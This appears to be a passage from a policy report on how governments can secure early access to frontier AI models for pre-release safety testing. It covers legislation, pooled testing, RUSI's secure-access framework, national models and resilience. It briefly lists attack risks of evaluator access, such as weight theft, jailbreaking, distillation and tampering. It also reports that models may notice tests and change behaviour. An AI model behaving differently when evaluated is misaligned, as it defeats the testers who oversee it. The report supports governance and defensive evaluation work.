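Dario Amodei, who heads a company that such a law would cover, also supports legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If evaluators got the model at the start of that wait, they would have at least twice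 the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. They would also see the model while the company was still using it internally, which a test just before launch misses.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That suspicion is fair when a chief executive proposes rules for his own industry. But a duty limited to the most powerful models would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals, so it wouldn't obviously keep small competitors out.

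British ministers have not been consistent about mandatory testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider forcing companies to test before deployment if regulation seemed the right tool, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make them test their own models and punish those that refuse. Smith opposed the clause and wrote two days before Parliament was due to debate it.

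On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before release. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Metreweli compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. Testing before release matters most for those models because nobody can recall them afterwards. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said the next day that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

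### Can one country's law reach an unreleased model?

Reynolds said that no single country could pass such a law. The EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but this is only a partial counterexample because the EU legislates for 27 countries. The requirement doesn't by itself give a government access to a model before launch. It does show that a legislature outside the United States can regulate the companies that build models, though not whether a foreign company would comply.

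The developer's home country can most easily require early access. A US federal law would bind American developers regardless of where, or whether, they planned to sell a model. Britain has some of this power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but DeepMind's parent company is American and most other frontier developers operate mainly abroad.

Any other government has to act through its control of its own market. A ban on selling untested models would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which wasn't sold in Britain. The government could instead require any developer that already sells models in Britain to submit its next one for testing, wherever it plans to launch it. The October clause is a step towards this. According to Smith, a developer could count as a critical supplier because an energy company or a data centre uses one of its models. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business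 and Trade Committee, also says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

A duty on the developer could in principle cover an unreleased model, but it would work only if the developer wanted access to the market enough to accept the test and its own government allowed it to comply. The June export controls would not have allowed it to comply.

Reynolds' main worry about the first condition is that Britain might pass the law and then lose "access to the frontier models". Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures give the worry only limited support. Britain had no testing law for frontier models, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU has the strictest AI law of the three, yet its rate was only about four percentage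 points higher than Britain's. Still, those additional releases could include the most capable models, and the effect of forcing developers to hand over models is unknown because the EU had not yet done it.

Officials also fear that AISI would lose the access it already has if a new regulator were created, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. Companies may be less open with testers whose findings could lead to a penalty. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes keeping the regulator and AISI apart, with strict limits on what they share. Financial services faced a similar problem, and companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the competition and communications regulators. The separation seems workable for ordinary findings, but it is harder to see AISI keeping quiet about a serious danger that a developer refused to fix.

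Keeping access voluntary also carries the risk that it could be interrupted. The Straits Times reported that a White House request interrupted AISI's access in September, and that the administration later dropped the request. A legal duty would end the reliance on permission, but it would not supply secure premises, money or testers.

### Pooled testing by middle powers

Countries that can't compel a developer to give them early access might have more success working together. On 28 April 2026, two weeks after AISI published its Mythos Preview results, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, and promised guidance in July on evaluating models.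 She also said the plan should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

The international network of testing institutes published its guidance on time. Nothing made public since then gives France, Germany or Canada a share of AISI's early access, and the coalition has no published budget or membership rules. The network's membership also differs slightly from the coalition's, because the United States is a member and Germany takes part only through the EU.

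Kendall did not explain how pooled testing would work. In the simplest version, several countries would pay for one institute. AISI receives £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter, so four equal partners could fund an institute of that size for £20 million a year each. They could also divide the work, with one country building cyber ranges and another testing biological knowledge. Adan and colleagues' conditions for joint testing, such as direct model access for every participant, would help prevent one member from running everything. But AISI's agreements are with individual companies, so it would presumably need their consent to let a Canadian or French team use an unreleased model.

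Critics think middle-power coalitions have too little leverage to get that consent. Schwab and colleagues set out two versions of this criticism. Anton Leicht argues that the EU's AI Act has already faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers. He adds that international agreements can't bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Chatham House, a British think tank, sees three barriers to global coordination: private companies hold the data on what models can do, geopolitical rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce anything. It expects real coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions provide a base.

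Neither criticism was aimed at Kendall's plan, and sharing tests is less demanding for a developer than obeying a new set of rules. The four countries can train staff and build test environments together even if Washington objects. But the criticism fully applies to obtaining the models. The coalition's best bargaining tool would be a joint threat to keep untested models out of its members' markets, and Reynolds has now rejected a testing duty for Britain, the coalition's most experienced member.

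Schwab and colleagues also discuss a more hopeful possibility, that voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests and market expectations that work much like regulation. This would require governments to agree on whose tests to use. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists several competing efforts, including a G7 project led by Japan and Sam Altman's call for a forum led by the United States. Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to broker an agreement. But Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, cites reports that the White House has warned the other members to stay "hands off" on global rules for AI.

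Pooling would mainly help with money and skill. A small country could get experienced testers without building its own institute, but it would still need the developer's permission.

### Secure access for private evaluators

Developers often give security as a reason for limiting what outsiders can see. A taskforce run by the think tank RUSI has tried to define that concern precisely enough to address it. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and three workshops held in late 2025. Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators.

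Its centrepiece is a matrix. Each row is a type of access, such as sending requests to a model, changing its internals or seeing its training data. Each column is a risk. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. The row for read-only access to a model's internals looks like this:

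| Risk | Rating | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Somebody copies the weights |
| Accidental exposure | High | A badly configured storage service exposes the weights or design secrets |
| Rebuilding the capability | Medium | Details of the design help a rival make a similar model |
| Jailbreaking | Medium | The internals show where the safety training is weak |
| Weaponisation | Medium | An attacker uses knowledge of the design to plan attacks |
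| Stolen logins | Medium | Somebody gets into the research environment with an evaluator's account |
| Altering the model | Not applicable | |
| Access that outlasts the test | Not applicable | |

A developer that receives a request for this access would first choose controls for the two risks rated high, theft and accidents. To prevent theft, it could keep the weights in a sealed computing environment where evaluators can study them but can't copy them. It could also log each session and agree with the evaluators on screening staff and destroying data after the test. To prevent accidents, both sides would add security training and a duty to report any leak.

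The last entry in the table looks wrong, because if a developer forgets to close an evaluator's account, whoever controls it can keep reading the model's internals. Hurel and colleagues themselves write that lingering access increases the danger for every type of access. They present the ratings as indicative and expect others to revise them.

Even the most limited access carries some risk. Someone who can only send queries could collect many answers and train a copy of the model on them, a method called distillation. The matrix therefore rates theft through ordinary queries as a medium risk. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used distillation on OpenAI's models. Access that lets an evaluator change the model's internals has the most serious ratings overall, because a hidden change would affect everyone who later used the model.

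The example closest to outside testing is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta gave the model to approved researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other examples come from elsewhere in the industry, including a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets about its AI data centres, and attackers who used stolen credentials from a chatbot supplier to reach its customers' data. These cases show that the risks are real, but they are little evidence of how often evaluators cause leaks. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that companies disclose few such incidents.

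A developer could also use the matrix as a list of reasons to refuse, since every type of access carries some risk. But a company that cites theft would have to explain why a sealed environment is not enough, which is harder than citing "security" in general. The framework would be most useful for deeper tests. Participants at a RUSI event in May thought it was no longer adequate to send a model requests and read its answers, partly because models may notice a test and change their behaviour. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* says evaluators may need to see a model's unedited reasoning and internal representations to deal with this.

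This proposal removes a security obstacle, but only for evaluators the developer already wants to admit. A government without a testing team could benefit by hiring one of these evaluators. It could also use the same controls in its own negotiations. ENISA's talks with Anthropic took months, and if concern about leaks was part of the delay, an agreed list of protections might have shortened them.

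### National models

A country that trained its own frontier model would not have to ask anyone for access to it. University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, examined this option in August, after the American export controls had shown how quickly foreign users could lose access to a model. They conclude that only a handful of states could train models as fast as the leaders.

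Staying at the frontier costs two to three and a half times as much each year as the year before. If a government had just enough money for a leading model today, the same budget would pay for between an eighth and about a forty-third of a new one in three years. The government would also need enough chips, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

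Even a successful national programme would only partly solve the problem of getting early warning. If a government's own model is a year behind, testing it reveals nothing about the new capability that an American company is about to release. The model could still be useful for defence, because a bank could use it to search its code for vulnerabilities and no foreign government could switch it off.

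Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries seek control over how models run instead of how companies train them. A country can keep open-weight models on its own computers, protect its own data, decide which services depend on AI, pool some capability with its neighbours and invest in skilled people. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other. Unlike a contract with Anthropic, a promise from the US government would address the source of the risk, although a later administration might break it.

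Open-weight models are a weaker fallback than they seem, for political as well as technical reasons. Many of the best ones are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if the United States asked its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of models and their backup.

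Supporters of national models can reply that high costs have not always stopped governments. Europe built the Galileo satellite system largely because the United States might deny it GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski use the same example to warn Washington that unexplained restrictions push allies to build expensive duplicate systems. The comparison probably overstates the case for national models, because a navigation satellite remains useful for many years, while a frontier model can fall behind within months.

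A national model would remove the need for permission to use a model of that quality, but it would make the shortages of money and skill much worse. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a country with limited resources would currently get more protection by improving the basic security of its critical infrastructure. The AI-run attacks documented by August relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. AISI's Zero Energy results weaken that argument a little, but the test network had no defenders and lacked recent security updates, so the results are weak evidence that basic security measures no longer work.

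### Assurance and resilience after release

The last proposal is for AISI to depend less on seeing models early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should build up other work. They still want it to test models before release, but note that any shift away from such testing would free some staff.

Some of that work would go into assurance, which gives buyers and users of AI independent evidence about how it behaves. AISI already publishes Inspect, free evaluation software that several other national institutes use. With steady government support, Inspect could become the common standard, which would make it cheaper to start new testing firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite an official estimate that Britain's assurance industry could grow from more than £1 billion a year now to almost £20 billion by 2030 if the government supports it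 well. But AISI is a research body, so ministers would first have to widen its remit.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to do more research on neglected problems, such as tracing which AI agent took an action and who was responsible for it. Such tracing would be valuable after an incident like the Medicare breach. Another candidate is verification, meaning tools that would let countries check whether others were keeping to an AI agreement. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton, who discloses running a company in the field, estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on the technical side of verification.

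Resilience means making society harder to damage, whichever model an attacker uses. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. On that view, governments have some time to reform institutions and strengthen defences even when a new model arrives without warning. Narayan, whose government has the best early access outside the United States, reached a similar practical conclusion in September, telling *Fortune* that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries had to "harden" their defences.

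The main difficulty is that defenders need to know what to prepare for. AISI's early tests helped the British government persuade businesses that the threat from Mythos Preview was real, and general advice to improve security might not have had the same effect. If AISI spent less time on frontier models, its staff might also lose the expertise that makes its advice useful. But one well-equipped institute that publishes its results can warn many countries at once. Most of the work that follows doesn't require access to the model, as the European Central Bank's demands on banks showed.

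Resilience is a less convincing answer to some biological risks. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues for model regulation partly because making a dangerous virus is much easier than stopping one. An attacker who fails can try again, and people are left unprotected if a vaccine comes late. Countries can prepare by watching for outbreaks and building up vaccine production, but they can't install a fix overnight as they can with software. For these risks, it matters more to prevent the release of a dangerous capability, which depends on somebody testing the model before it is released.

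This proposal would make the lack of permission or legal power matter less, but unlike the others, it does not try to get anyone a model sooner. A government can begin without a developer's consent, though it still needs money and skilled people. Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year, about 25,000 times AISI's annual funding, and called on developers to do more for the organisations that defend critical infrastructure.
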